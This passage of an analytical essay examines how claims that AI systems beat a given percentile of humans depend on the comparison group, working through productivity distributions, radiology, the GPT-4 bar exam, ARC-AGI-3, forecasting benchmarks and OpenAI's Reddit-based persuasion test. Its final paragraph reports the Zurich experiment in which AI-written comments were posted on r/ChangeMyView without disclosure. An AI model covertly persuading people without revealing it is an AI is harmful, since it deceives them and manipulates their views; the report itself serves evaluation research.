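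All eleven samples in which the normal distribution fit best are in the "Other jobs" row. They include four of the eight groups of bank tellers, two of the three groups of card-punch operators, and the electrical fixture assemblers. The three groups of fundraising callers, whose job is the closest to persuasion, each fit a different distribution best (normal, exponential, and power law with a cutoff). Some of these samples, such as the 40 fixture assemblers and 35 wirers, are so small that they would usually not include a one-in-a-thousand worker. But there may be no such workers in a factory where most people work at the speed of the line.

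### Which fields have long tails

In heavy-tailed fields, as mentioned earlier, the top 1% account for 4% to over 80% of the total, and the top 10% account for a third to almost all of it. These figures come from Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd's 2021 review, the basis of 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*. Start-ups are the most extreme case. In a sample from Y Combinator, which funds and advises new firms, about 1% of founders held 80% of the equity value. Scientific citations, income and media sales also had heavy tails.

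Ordinary jobs are at the other end of the range. For less complex work, such as that of a cook or mail carrier, *How much does performance differ between people?* relies on a large meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It describes performance in these jobs as normally distributed, with the top 1% accounting for 3% to 3.7% of the total. These shares don't fit a normal distribution very well. If the top 1% held 3% of the total, the standard deviation would have to be three quarters of the average, and about one worker in eleven would produce less than nothing. Either performance in these jobs is somewhat skewed or the reported share is too high. The difference between 3.7% in a "thin-tailed" job and 4% in the least unequal "heavy-tailed" field is also tiny, so the two labels aren't very informative near the boundary.

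The review also found that distributions often become more heavy-tailed among better performers. For example, the top 1% of scientists differ more from one another than scientists in general do. This is hard to explain by selection from the top of a bell curve, because the higher the cutoff, the closer together the people above it are. Selection may explain much of the skew in moderately unequal fields, but it probably can't explain the differences among top scientists.

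*A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance*, a 2016 paper, draws on research in science, sport, literature, music and politics. It similarly finds that when researchers measure excellence by counting what people produce, the results are strongly skewed and range over several orders of magnitude. Power laws and stretched exponentials fit the results best. A stretched exponential falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but faster than a power law.

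"Heavy-tailed" is a fair description of citations, start-up value, media sales and income. It is defensible for publication counts, which a lognormal distribution fits about as well as any other. Career totals in sport, politics and entertainment are clearly more unequal than a bell curve, but for most of them the evidence favours a tail that eventually falls about as fast as an exponential. Output in routine jobs shows little sign of a long tail. These are all measures of output, so they don't show how much of the inequality comes from skill.

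### How small differences in skill grow

The physicist William Shockley offered one explanation in 1957, arguing that publishing a scientific paper takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and persisting through revisions. If output depends on the product of eight such abilities, someone who is 50% better at each will publish about 25 times as much, since 1.5 to the eighth power is about 25.6.

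Shockley's arithmetic is right, but his example assumes that one person is ahead on every ability. If people differ by about 15% on each of the eight abilities (a standard deviation of 0.15 in the logarithm) and the abilities are unrelated, strengths and weaknesses partly cancel. The 99th percentile of output is then 2.7 times the median, and the top 1% produce about 3% of the total, roughly the share reported for cooks and mail carriers. If the abilities are perfectly correlated, so that the best writer is also the best at finding problems, the 99th percentile is 16 times the median and the top 1% produce 13%. Most real cases are somewhere in between. The length of the tail therefore depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated, and multiplication alone doesn't guarantee a long one in practice.

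80,000 Hours also points to "O-ring" production, in which a task succeeds only if every step does. The name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a task has 20 steps, a worker who gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time, while a worker who gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 36% of the time, about three times as often. But the success rate cannot exceed 100%, so even a perfect worker would complete the task less than three times as often as the 95% worker. O-ring production makes mediocre workers look much worse than good ones, but it creates a long upper tail only if something else is unlimited, such as the value of the task or the number of steps a person may attempt.

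A third route is cumulative advantage, in which success brings resources that make further success easier. A scientist with a well-known paper attracts grants and good students, who help write more papers. If two scientists start with the same output, and one's grows by 10% a year and the other's by 15%, the second will be producing nearly four times as much after 30 years. Joo and colleagues note that under this mechanism, some people may accumulate so much at the start, by chance, that others who work faster never catch up.

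They doubt that cumulative advantage explains most of their data. They attribute lognormal curves to cumulative advantage and exponential-type curves to "incremental differentiation", in which people add to their totals at different steady rates. Since exponential-type curves fit best in most samples, they infer that steady differences in rate are usually enough. This inference is weaker than the curve-fitting it rests on, because a lognormal can come from Shockley's multiplied abilities just as well as from cumulative advantage, and the top of a bell curve can look exponential without any accumulation. *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* makes the same point about excellence generally, that the shape of a distribution doesn't reveal what produced it.

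Markets can make differences in success much larger than differences in skill. A recording costs almost nothing to copy, so a singer whom most listeners slightly prefer can sell to nearly all of them, while a slightly better cook can serve only as many people as one kitchen can feed. Competitions with a single winner have the same effect because of their rules. A sprinter who runs 100 metres in ten seconds flat is one of the fastest few hundred men in history and takes only about 4% longer than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds, but he would win very few medals in races against Bolt. Medal counts are therefore a very poor measure of how much faster one man runs than another, though they measure winning well.

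Finally, luck can produce a long tail among people of equal skill, as in the earlier coin game. Even when people differ in skill, if output is the sum of thin-tailed skill and heavy-tailed luck, then output is also heavy-tailed, and the people at the very top are mostly the luckiest. According to Joo and colleagues, a series of experiments on music markets found that the success of the best songs was the hardest to predict.

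Checking whether earlier measurements predict later results helps separate lasting differences from luck. 80,000 Hours finds the clearest evidence in science. High-school scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications, and early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck. Todd concludes that predictable differences are still heavy-tailed in some important fields, but usually less so than past results alone suggest. He estimates that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. On a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 1, moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile multiplies output by 2.2, so his estimate implies a fairly heavy tail.

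### Is skill heavy-tailed too?

Total output is a poor guide to skill because it also depends on opportunity. In the athlete samples from 2012, career fielding errors in Major League Baseball are skewed in much the same way as career points or wins. A player has to be good enough to keep his place for many seasons before he can make hundreds of errors, so a very high total probably reflects a long career more than clumsiness. Long careers also inflate totals of home runs and publications.

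*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) tries to account for differences in resources by estimating how much research a professor produces from a given amount of time and money. Instead of counting papers, it uses a survey that asked research-active professors at about 150 major US institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of funding, and $68 to be free of an hour of administration.

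If everyone valued research equally, a researcher who would pay twice as much for the same funding must expect to get twice as much out of it. The full model allows for people who care more about salary or free time, and for research that depends more on money or more on hours of work.

Within broad fields, a professor at the 90th percentile is estimated to be about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. In narrower fields, after adjusting for other differences, the ratio is about 29. If productivity were lognormal, a ratio of 29 would mean a sigma of 1.3, and the top 1% of professors would produce about 16% of the total output if all had equal resources. Bertolotti and colleagues also find that the top of the distribution behaves like a power law.

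The three economists treat these figures as a ceiling, with good reason. The figures come from hypothetical choices and reflect what professors believe about their own productivity, so a few very confident people could lengthen the tail without being any better at research. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th can also be large because the least productive professors do very little research. Most importantly, the method cannot separate fixed ability from accumulated advantages, such as a good laboratory or a famous name. Even so, differences in productivity account for only about half of the variation in estimated output. The rest comes from other differences, including how much time and money people have.

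Some of the samples from ordinary jobs come closer to measuring skill under fixed conditions. One measures typing speed in words per minute, which a typist can't raise through reputation or a longer career. In the analysis by Joo and colleagues, typing speeds followed a Weibull distribution, which they group with the normal. Two of the three samples of card-punch operators and the one sample of paper sorters were normally distributed. All these jobs are repetitive manual work, limited by how fast hands can move, so they may be a poor guide to mathematics or programming, where a good idea can save a great deal of work. Bertolotti and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant as showing differences among individual programmers about as wide as those they estimate among the professors.

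The evidence for heavy-tailed skill is much weaker than the evidence for heavy-tailed output. Olympiad scores suggest that lasting differences in ability contribute to the heavy tail in science, and the professors' answers suggest that these differences may be very large, but neither shows that ability has a heavy tail. In Shockley's model, eight abilities that each roughly follow a bell curve can produce a heavy tail in the number of papers people write. One could fairly reply that the skill that matters is the ability to write good papers, and that the eight abilities are just its ingredients. In that case the skill is heavy-tailed too, at least among people with the same time and resources.

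This affects how to interpret an AI system's percentile. If the system takes a test on which everyone has the same time and tools, the long tails in citations or company value are the wrong evidence for how far ahead the best people are. Those tails reflect decades of accumulated advantage and markets that reward small leads, both of which are absent from the test. They are relevant to claims about doing a job, such as producing research or building companies, because the top people account for much of the result. But a system that matches their skill won't automatically match their output, which came partly from resources and luck.

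O'Boyle has also moved towards a more relative view of top performers. O'Boyle and Götz (2025) argue in *Rethinking stardom* that whether someone counts as a star depends on the type of performance, the comparison group, how long they are observed and the threshold. For example, a scientist with ten articles in agriculture's top journals was in the top 2% of authors in the 2012 data, but that group excluded everyone who had never published in those journals.

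## Which humans the percentile refers to

An AI system's percentile depends on which humans it is compared with, just as an agricultural scientist in the top 2% of published authors would rank even higher among all adults.

Researchers mostly choose among five populations. The widest is everyone, or every adult. A narrower one is educated adults, usually people who finished secondary school or university. Many studies use people who chose to take part, such as contest entrants, exam candidates and paid volunteers. Others use practitioners, who do the task for a living or hold a qualification in it. A few use top practitioners, the small group with the best records.

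### Converting between nested groups

Suppose practitioners are a share f of a population and every one of them is better at the task than everyone else. If a system beats a share q of the practitioners, the only people who outperform it are the other practitioners. They make up f × (1 − q) of the population, so

overall percentile = 1 − f × (1 − q)

Radiology is a good test case because few people without training can read an X-ray. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) compared CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with four practising radiologists at Stanford on 420 images. They measured performance with F1, a kind of average of the share of a reader's pneumonia diagnoses that are right and the share of pneumonia cases the reader finds. CheXNet scored 0.435. Three radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365 and 0.383, and the fourth scored 0.442, so q was three quarters.

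Now assume, purely for the sake of round numbers, that one adult in 5,000 is a radiologist.

| Share of radiologists beaten | Percentile among all adults | Adults per million who do better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98th | 200 |
| Half | 99.99th | 100 |
| Three quarters (CheXNet) | 99.995th | 50 |
| 99% | 99.9998th | 2 |

A program that read X-rays worse than every radiologist would still outperform 99.98% of adults. The claim that it reads X-rays better than 99.9% of people would be true, but a hospital couldn't tell from it whether the program reads them as well as a radiologist.

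Ranking a system against the general population also makes a test against four radiologists look more informative than it is. If the four were a random sample of the profession, beating three of them would be compatible with beating anywhere from about 19% to 99% of all radiologists (a 95% confidence interval). Among all adults, that range becomes the 99.98th to the 99.9999th percentile, which looks precise only because almost no adults can do the task.

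The formula gives the highest overall percentile that is compatible with q, because it assumes that the system beats everyone who isn't a practitioner. If it beats only a share r of them, then

overall percentile = f × q + (1 − f) × r

When professionals are a tiny fraction f of the population, the overall percentile depends almost entirely on r, the share of non-professionals the system beats. A system that beats 99% of non-professionals is at about the 99th percentile overall, whether it beats all the professionals or none. This matters for skills that people pick up without formal training, such as writing, forecasting or persuasion, where some amateurs are better than some professionals.

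Going in the other direction, from an overall percentile to a rank among practitioners, the first formula becomes

q = 1 − (1 − overall percentile) / f

If one person in ten is a practitioner, a system at the 99th percentile of all people beats 90% of practitioners. If only one in 5,000 is, the formula gives a negative number, so the system is worse than every practitioner.

Restricting the comparison to professionals makes a percentile much more informative, but it narrows the relative gap between the typical person and the best only in some distributions. Suppose the practitioners are the best 1% of adults at a task. On the bell curve used earlier, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, they all score at least 135, their median is 139, and the top 1% of them score at least 156. On the power law with an alpha of 2, they all score at least 10, their median is 14, and the top 1%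 of them score at least 100. In the power law, the 99th-percentile practitioner therefore scores about seven times as high as the median practitioner, which is the same ratio as in the whole population.

### Who decides the right answer

The CheXNet comparison had no independent answer key. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each of the five readers, including CheXNet, against the labels of the other four and averaged the results. The scores therefore measure agreement among the readers, and a radiologist who correctly identified pneumonia that all the others missed would have received a lower score for doing so.

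The team's 2018 follow-up, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, tested a new program, CheXNeXt, on 14 conditions and used a new answer key, the majority vote of three specialists in chest imaging. *AI-Driven Thoracic X-ray Diagnostics* tabulates the results, which show no clear difference between the program and the radiologists on pneumonia. The program was better at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, while the radiologists were better at detecting enlarged hearts, emphysema and hernias. The claim "better than most radiologists" therefore applied, at best, to one condition scored in one way.

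### One bar exam score, four percentiles

The same score can fall at very different percentiles even when everyone in the comparison has similar training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile, or the top 10% of test takers, and newspapers and legal scholars widely repeated the claim.

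OpenAI did not say which test takers it meant. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source and found that the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. In a footnote to an early draft, the researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts of this kind came from Illinois, whose exam was similar. The chart for February 2019 put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

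Most law graduates take the bar exam in July, and most February candidates are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters score much lower on average, so the same score falls at a higher percentile in February than in July.

Martínez worked out where GPT-4's score would fall in three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
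|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July row comes from another Illinois chart. Even the July group is weaker than a typical class of law graduates, because about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters. Martínez had no chart for the last two rows, so he assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve. He took the average, 287.6, from official figures and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. He then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, to estimate GPT-4's rank among people qualified to become lawyers.

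The abstract gives the last figure as the 48th percentile, which people usually quote, but the results section gives the 45th. The nested-group formula applies here because everyone who passed scored higher than everyone who failed, and it indicates that the 45th is right. About 69% of first-time candidates score at least 270. If GPT-4 beat 45% of them, its percentile among all first-time candidates would be 1 − 0.69 × 0.55, or 62%, which matches the table. The 48th percentile is what Martínez's own conversion chart gives for a score of 300.

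GPT-4's score was the same in all four rows. It was about 10 points above the average for first-time candidates on a 400-point scale, or less than a third of a standard deviation. That is a respectable result for a model from early 2023, but "top 10%" suggests a larger lead over the average candidate.

The essay column is the least reliable part of the table. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no official rubric and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays were the model's. A trained examiner might have given a higher or lower mark, and near the middle of a bell curve a few points can change the percentile substantially.

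The technical report also lists GPT-4's percentiles on many other exams in a single table, and each exam has its own population. Bar candidates are law graduates, Advanced Placement (AP) candidates are mostly American high-school students who chose a harder course, and GRE candidates hope to go to graduate school. GPT-4 was at about the 54th percentile in GRE writing and between the 8th and 22nd in AP English Literature. Without knowing how the two groups compare, a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the tests and how much from the candidates.

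### Volunteers, pay and working conditions

People who volunteer for a test differ from those who don't, and this can raise or lower the baseline. Volunteers may be keener and more practised than average, like entrants in Codeforces contests. They may also be less skilled than professionals, or less willing to work hard when the result doesn't affect them.

A forecasting tournament can attract both kinds of volunteer. Suppose 1,000 people enter but only 50 forecast regularly, and a bot beats all the casual entrants and 20 of the 50 regulars. By the nested-group formula, the bot is at the 97th percentile among all entrants (1 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.97). Among the regulars it is only at the 40th, so a bot that looks elite in the full field looks slightly below average among people who forecast regularly.

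Low effort inflates the percentile by the same arithmetic. Suppose 30% of the participants in a study click through the questions without thinking, and a system beats all of them and half of the rest. The system is at the 65th percentile (1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65), although it is only as good as the median person who tried. Paying people for good results should reduce this problem, but it can create others.

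*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests players on small puzzle games, called environments, that come with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They were paid $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for each environment they solved. A few people abandoned the harder games and raced through as many easy ones as they could find. This could earn them more in bonuses, but it made their results a poor measure of human ability, so the foundation excluded their sessions.

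The exclusion seems right for a test of what people can do, but it would be wrong for a test of what they typically do, since some workers in real jobs also look for the easiest tasks. Either way, it raises the human baseline, so a report needs to mention it.

Time limits also affect who counts as having succeeded. The ARC Prize Foundation asked people to stop after about 20 minutes on one environment and cut them off at 30, so someone who would have solved it in 40 minutes counts as having failed. AI systems have a limit on actions instead. The foundation stops a run when the system has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, and thinking time doesn't count toward that limit.

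The tools and information available in a test can favour either side. Candidates sit the bar exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had absorbed a huge amount of legal text in training, which Martínez compares to taking the exam with the books open. In the CheXNet study, neither the program nor the radiologists could see the patient's history or a side view of the chest. This handicapped the radiologists, who normally use that information, but not CheXNet, which had no way of using it. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite research showing that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view and that radiologists do worse without the history.

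An AI system's percentile also depends on how it is prompted. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice half of the bar exam with two kinds of prompt. Its score would have placed it at the 70th percentile of July candidates when the prompt simply asked it to answer the question, and at the 95th when the prompt included worked examples and more careful instructions.

Sometimes a low human score reflects a bad answer key rather than a lack of skill or effort. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 paid participants questions from nine AI tests of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, less than they would have by guessing. Most participants rated one remark as fairly supportive,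 but the official answer classed it as unsupportive. A model that reproduced such answers perfectly would score far above the human average by disagreeing with most people about which remarks are supportive. The participants answered with sliders instead of picking an option, which may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not a result below chance.

### Baselines in current tests

Recent attempts to measure general intelligence have chosen quite different groups of people to compare with AI. In their Google DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want a wide sample because they are interested in the full range of human ability, and they add the education requirement because many real-world tasks depend on knowledge learned at school. They also ask that people and AI systems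 get the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

A representative sample will contain almost no practitioners of any specialised job. If one adult in 5,000 is a radiologist, a random sample of 1,000 adults has about an 82% chance of containing none. This matters little for faculties such as memory and attention, which everyone uses, but it would be a serious problem when grading medical diagnosis or legal drafting, because the sample's 99th percentile could be well below the least competent professional.

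*A Definition of AGI* compares AI systems with a "well-educated adult" rather than with a tested group. Hendrycks and his co-authors exclude the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults, which they call superhuman, as well as specialised professional know-how. Well-educated people often have each ability on the list, but fewer have all of them. If 80% of well-educated adults had each of ten abilities, and the abilities were unrelated, only 11% would have all ten. Abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but a system with a full score could still be more versatile than most of the adults it is supposed to match.

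ARC-AGI-3 compares AI systems with members of the public by the number of actions they need. Ten people try each environment. For each level, the ARC Prize Foundation ranks those who completed it by number of actions and uses the "upper median" as the baseline. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-best result. An AI system's score for the level is the square of the ratio of the baseline to its own number of actions, so it gets full marks for matching the baseline and a quarter of the marks for taking twice as many actions.

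This ranking leaves out people who fail a level, so the baseline is higher than it first appears, and it varies with how many people finish. If four of the ten complete a level, the baseline is the third-best person, who did better than seven of the ten. If all ten complete it, the baseline is the sixth-best, who did better than four. A full score could therefore correspond to anything from about the 40th to the 80th percentile of the people tested.

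The foundation reported that humans can solve 100% of the environments, while the leading AI models scored below 1% in March 2026. The 100% means that at least two of the ten people completed every level of each environment, whereas the models' figure is an efficiency score. A typical member of the public would score less than 100% on the models' scale, since anyone who fails a level gets nothing for it. This hardly affected the conclusion in March, when the models scored close to zero, but it will matter for systems that score 60% or 70%, which may already be doing better than most of the public.

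### Forecasting against the public and against superforecasters

Forecasting research avoids some of this confusion by keeping its human groups separate. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, measures how accurately forecasters assign probabilities to future events. It has one baseline for the general public and another for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

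By October 2025, the AI systems had passed the public but not the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published that month, the median public forecast had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd within a year. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). A headline that AI had overtaken human forecasters would have been wrong about the people whom governments and investors would most want to consult.

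By July 2026 this second gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems, led by one from Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often concern one-off events.

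The superforecaster baseline is the median of a group's forecasts. Combining forecasts cancels out many individual errors, so the median is usually more accurate than most of the group's members. A system that only matches the median probably forecasts better than the typical superforecaster.

The baseline also dates from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that its initial superforecaster sample and its latest models had no questions in common, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the problem among its caveats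 and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. People's unaided judgement probably hasn't changed much in two years, but their tools have, and a superforecaster today could consult the same models that are being compared with the 2024 baseline.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by having people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had been ahead by 20 points.

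Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and the best bot beat the other six. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the open Metaculus Cup that summer, a bot was in first place on 20 August, ahead of every human entrant. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard he reproduces is the tournament's own. The two competitions did not necessarily have the same bots or questions, so a rank in one can't be converted exactly into a rank in the other. Still, the best AI forecasters of summer 2026 could rank first in an open contest and fifth in a field that included ten professionals.

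Metaculus is the better source on top forecasters because it needs no adjustment for difficulty. But ten people are too few to show precisely where the best bot would rank among all professional forecasters. If the ten were a random sample, beating six of them would be compatible with beating anywhere from about 26% to 88% of professional forecasters.

### Reporting who the humans were

Most of the problems in this section would be easy to spot if developers described their human participants properly. Reports on new models may claim a score "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were, an observation that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) attributes to K. Wei and colleagues' 2025 review of human baselines in AI evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues add that some reports give no human comparison at all, even when it would be highly relevant.

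STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The choice of baseline is especially important in this field, because a model that knows more about growing viruses than the average adult may still pose little danger, but it may pose a great deal if it also knows more than most virologists.

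For tests with a human baseline, STREAM asks developers to describe the participants, how they recruited them, and how they got them to perform the task. It also asks for statistics on the human results and for any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Developers who use no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

The GPT-4 bar exam claim would fail the first of these requirements, since OpenAI named neither the sitting nor the candidates. The CheXNet study would do much better. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave the radiologists' years of experience (4, 7, 25 and 28), listed what information they lacked and published a separate score for each. The abstract mentions only that CheXNet exceeded the radiologists' average, but readers can tell from the individual scores that it beat three of them and not the fourth.

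STREAM covers how developers report a test, not the quality of the test, so a developer could follow it fully and still compare a model with the wrong people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against the standard. All three developers included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

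## Persuasion measured against Reddit commenters

Most people learn to persuade by doing it, and few have a qualification in it, so it is hard to say who counts as skilled. Two prominent attempts to rank AI systems at persuasion compared them with a group that was easy to reach, people who comment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView.

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a poster states an opinion and the reasons for it, and other users argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster replies with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed. A bot called DeltaBot confirms the deltas and keeps a leaderboard. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) call this a favourable setting for persuasion because posters accept that they may be wrong, must give their reasons in at least 500 characters and must engage with their challengers.

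Even so, deltas are rare. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) counted about 3.7 million comments on social and political posts, and 38,165 of them, about 1%, won a delta. A delta also doesn't always mean that the poster switched sides. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals from modifications, where posters qualify their position, and from concessions, where they admit a good point without fully changing their mind. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, and that early entry helped even people new to the forum.

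Users of r/ChangeMyView are not typical of Reddit users, let alone of adults in general. Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, compared people who had posted political or social opinions on r/ChangeMyView with users of r/AskReddit, the site's most popular general forum. The r/ChangeMyView posters wrote nearly four times as many comments and took part in more than twice as many forums. They probably argue better than the average person because they choose to practise, but they are volunteers with little at stake if they argue badly.

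### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report for its o1 model, describes a test built from the forum's archive. OpenAI collected posts and "persuasive human responses" to them, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human reply or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these evaluations to calculate what it called a percentile, the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply got a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one.

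The models improved quickly on this measure. Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* (2025) puts GPT-3.5, from 2022, at the 38th percentile, o1-mini at the 77th and o1 in the high 80s. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* places o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI described anything above the 95th as "clear superhuman performance", and none of these models scored that high.

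OpenAI did not explain how it chose the human replies or define "persuasive", and the model's percentile depends heavily on both. Ars Technica describes the replies as random, in which case most had probably changed nobody's mind. If "persuasive" meant that they had won a delta, the baseline was roughly the best 1% of comments. By the nested-group formula from the previous section, a model that beat 82% of that 1% would be at about the 99.8th percentile of all comments. That figure is too high because early comments win deltas that better late ones miss.

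Ties are another problem, because two replies graded from 1 to 5 will often get the same grade. If human and AI replies were equally good and their grades were spread evenly over the five values, a fifth of the comparisons would be ties and each side would win 40%. GPT-3.5's 38% would then be close to parity if OpenAI counted ties against the model, and clearly below it if OpenAI split them. Counting ties as losses would also prevent a model from ever passing the 95% mark if more than 5% of the human replies had earned a 5, since no reply can outscore a 5.

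The test measures how persuasive an argument looks to a third party, because the evaluators were not the people whose opinions were being challenged. A reply graded 2 ranks above one graded 1 even if neither would persuade anyone. OpenAI concluded that o1 "does not outperform top human writers" without comparing it with a separate group of top writers.

OpenAI rated o1 a "Medium" risk for persuasion and described its abilities as human-level. According to Ars Technica, the company reserved its highest risk level, "Critical", for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. That definition is based on the size of the effect on people, not on a comparison with human persuaders, so a model could beat every Reddit comment ever written without meeting it. In the *deep research system card*, where the models again scored between 80% and 90%, OpenAI said it was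 reconsidering how it tests persuasion, because real influence campaigns also depend on personalization, distribution and repeated exposure.

### What 82% means

OpenAI reported a probability of superiority, which equals the average percentile of the model's replies among the human replies. A model would score 82% if all its replies were at the 82nd percentile, or if half were at the 64th and half at the 100th.

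This is different from the percentile of the model's average reply. Suppose the quality of human replies follows a bell curve, and the quality of the model's replies follows another with the same standard deviation and a higher average. The difference between a random model reply and a random human reply then also follows a bell curve, but with a standard deviation √2 times as large, because both replies vary. If d is the model's average lead in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations, then

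probability of superiority = Φ(d / √2)

percentile of the model's average reply = Φ(d)

Φ(0.915) is about 82%, so d is 0.915 × √2, or about 1.29. A reply 1.29 standard deviations above the human average beats about 90% of human replies.

| Probability of superiority | Model's average lead (standard deviations) | Percentile of its average reply |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (GPT-3.5) | −0.43 | 33rd |
| 77% (o1-mini) | 1.04 | 85th |
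| 82% | 1.29 | 90th |
| 88% | 1.66 | 95th |
| 95% ("clear superhuman") | 2.33 | 99th |

On these assumptions, OpenAI's superhuman mark is stricter than it sounds, since a model's average reply has to be at about the 99th percentile to reach it. If the model's replies vary less than people's, the two percentiles are closer together. For example, if the model's spread is half the human spread, an 82% probability of superiority puts its average reply at about the 85th percentile.

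Beating a single opponent is also much easier than beating everyone in a discussion. In the r/ChangeMyView archive that *ARGUS* (2026) uses, the average post drew about 50 comments and 24 participants. If a model always wrote at exactly the 82nd percentile, its reply would beat all of 20 random human replies only about 2% of the time (0.82^20).

A random human reply would come top more often than that, one time in 21 (nearly 5%). The random commenter is much worse on average but occasionally brilliant, while a model whose replies are always at the 82nd percentile never is. If the quality of model and human replies follows bell curves with equal spread, the model is sometimes brilliant too and comes top about 31% of the time. At the extreme, a model that writes an unbeatable reply 82% of the time and a hopeless one otherwise comes top 82% of the time. All three models would get the same score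 on OpenAI's test.

A model at the 95% mark would beat all 20 replies about 36% of the time if its own replies were all equally persuasive, and about 66% of the time if the persuasiveness of model and human replies followed bell curves with equal spread. Even a model that OpenAI would call clearly superhuman could therefore lose fairly often to the best comment in an ordinary discussion.

### From replies to people

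The headline about "82 percent of Reddit users" described a comparison between replies as a comparison between people. The same person writes both good and bad replies, so people's averages differ less than individual replies do. How much less depends on how consistent each person is.

Suppose half of the variance in reply quality (the square of the standard deviation) comes from differences between people and half from variation within each person's writing. The standard deviation of people's averages is then 0.71 times that of single replies. A model whose average is 1.29 single-reply standard deviations above the human average would be ahead of about 97% of people. If only a quarter of the variance came from differences between people, it would be ahead of 99.5%. If each person's writing were perfectly consistent, it would be ahead of 90%.

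The headline therefore probably understates how the models ranked among the people in the baseline, if the human replies were a fair sample of those people's work. Still, 82% is not a rank among people, because OpenAI never scored individual users. Its data could not show whether the best commenters were slightly or vastly better than the model.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich did score individual users. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a 2025 extended abstract whose authors asked to remain anonymous, describes the results. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' semi-automated accounts replied to 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView without disclosing that an AI had written the comments. The researchers then counted the deltas that original posters awarded to comments that had changed their view.

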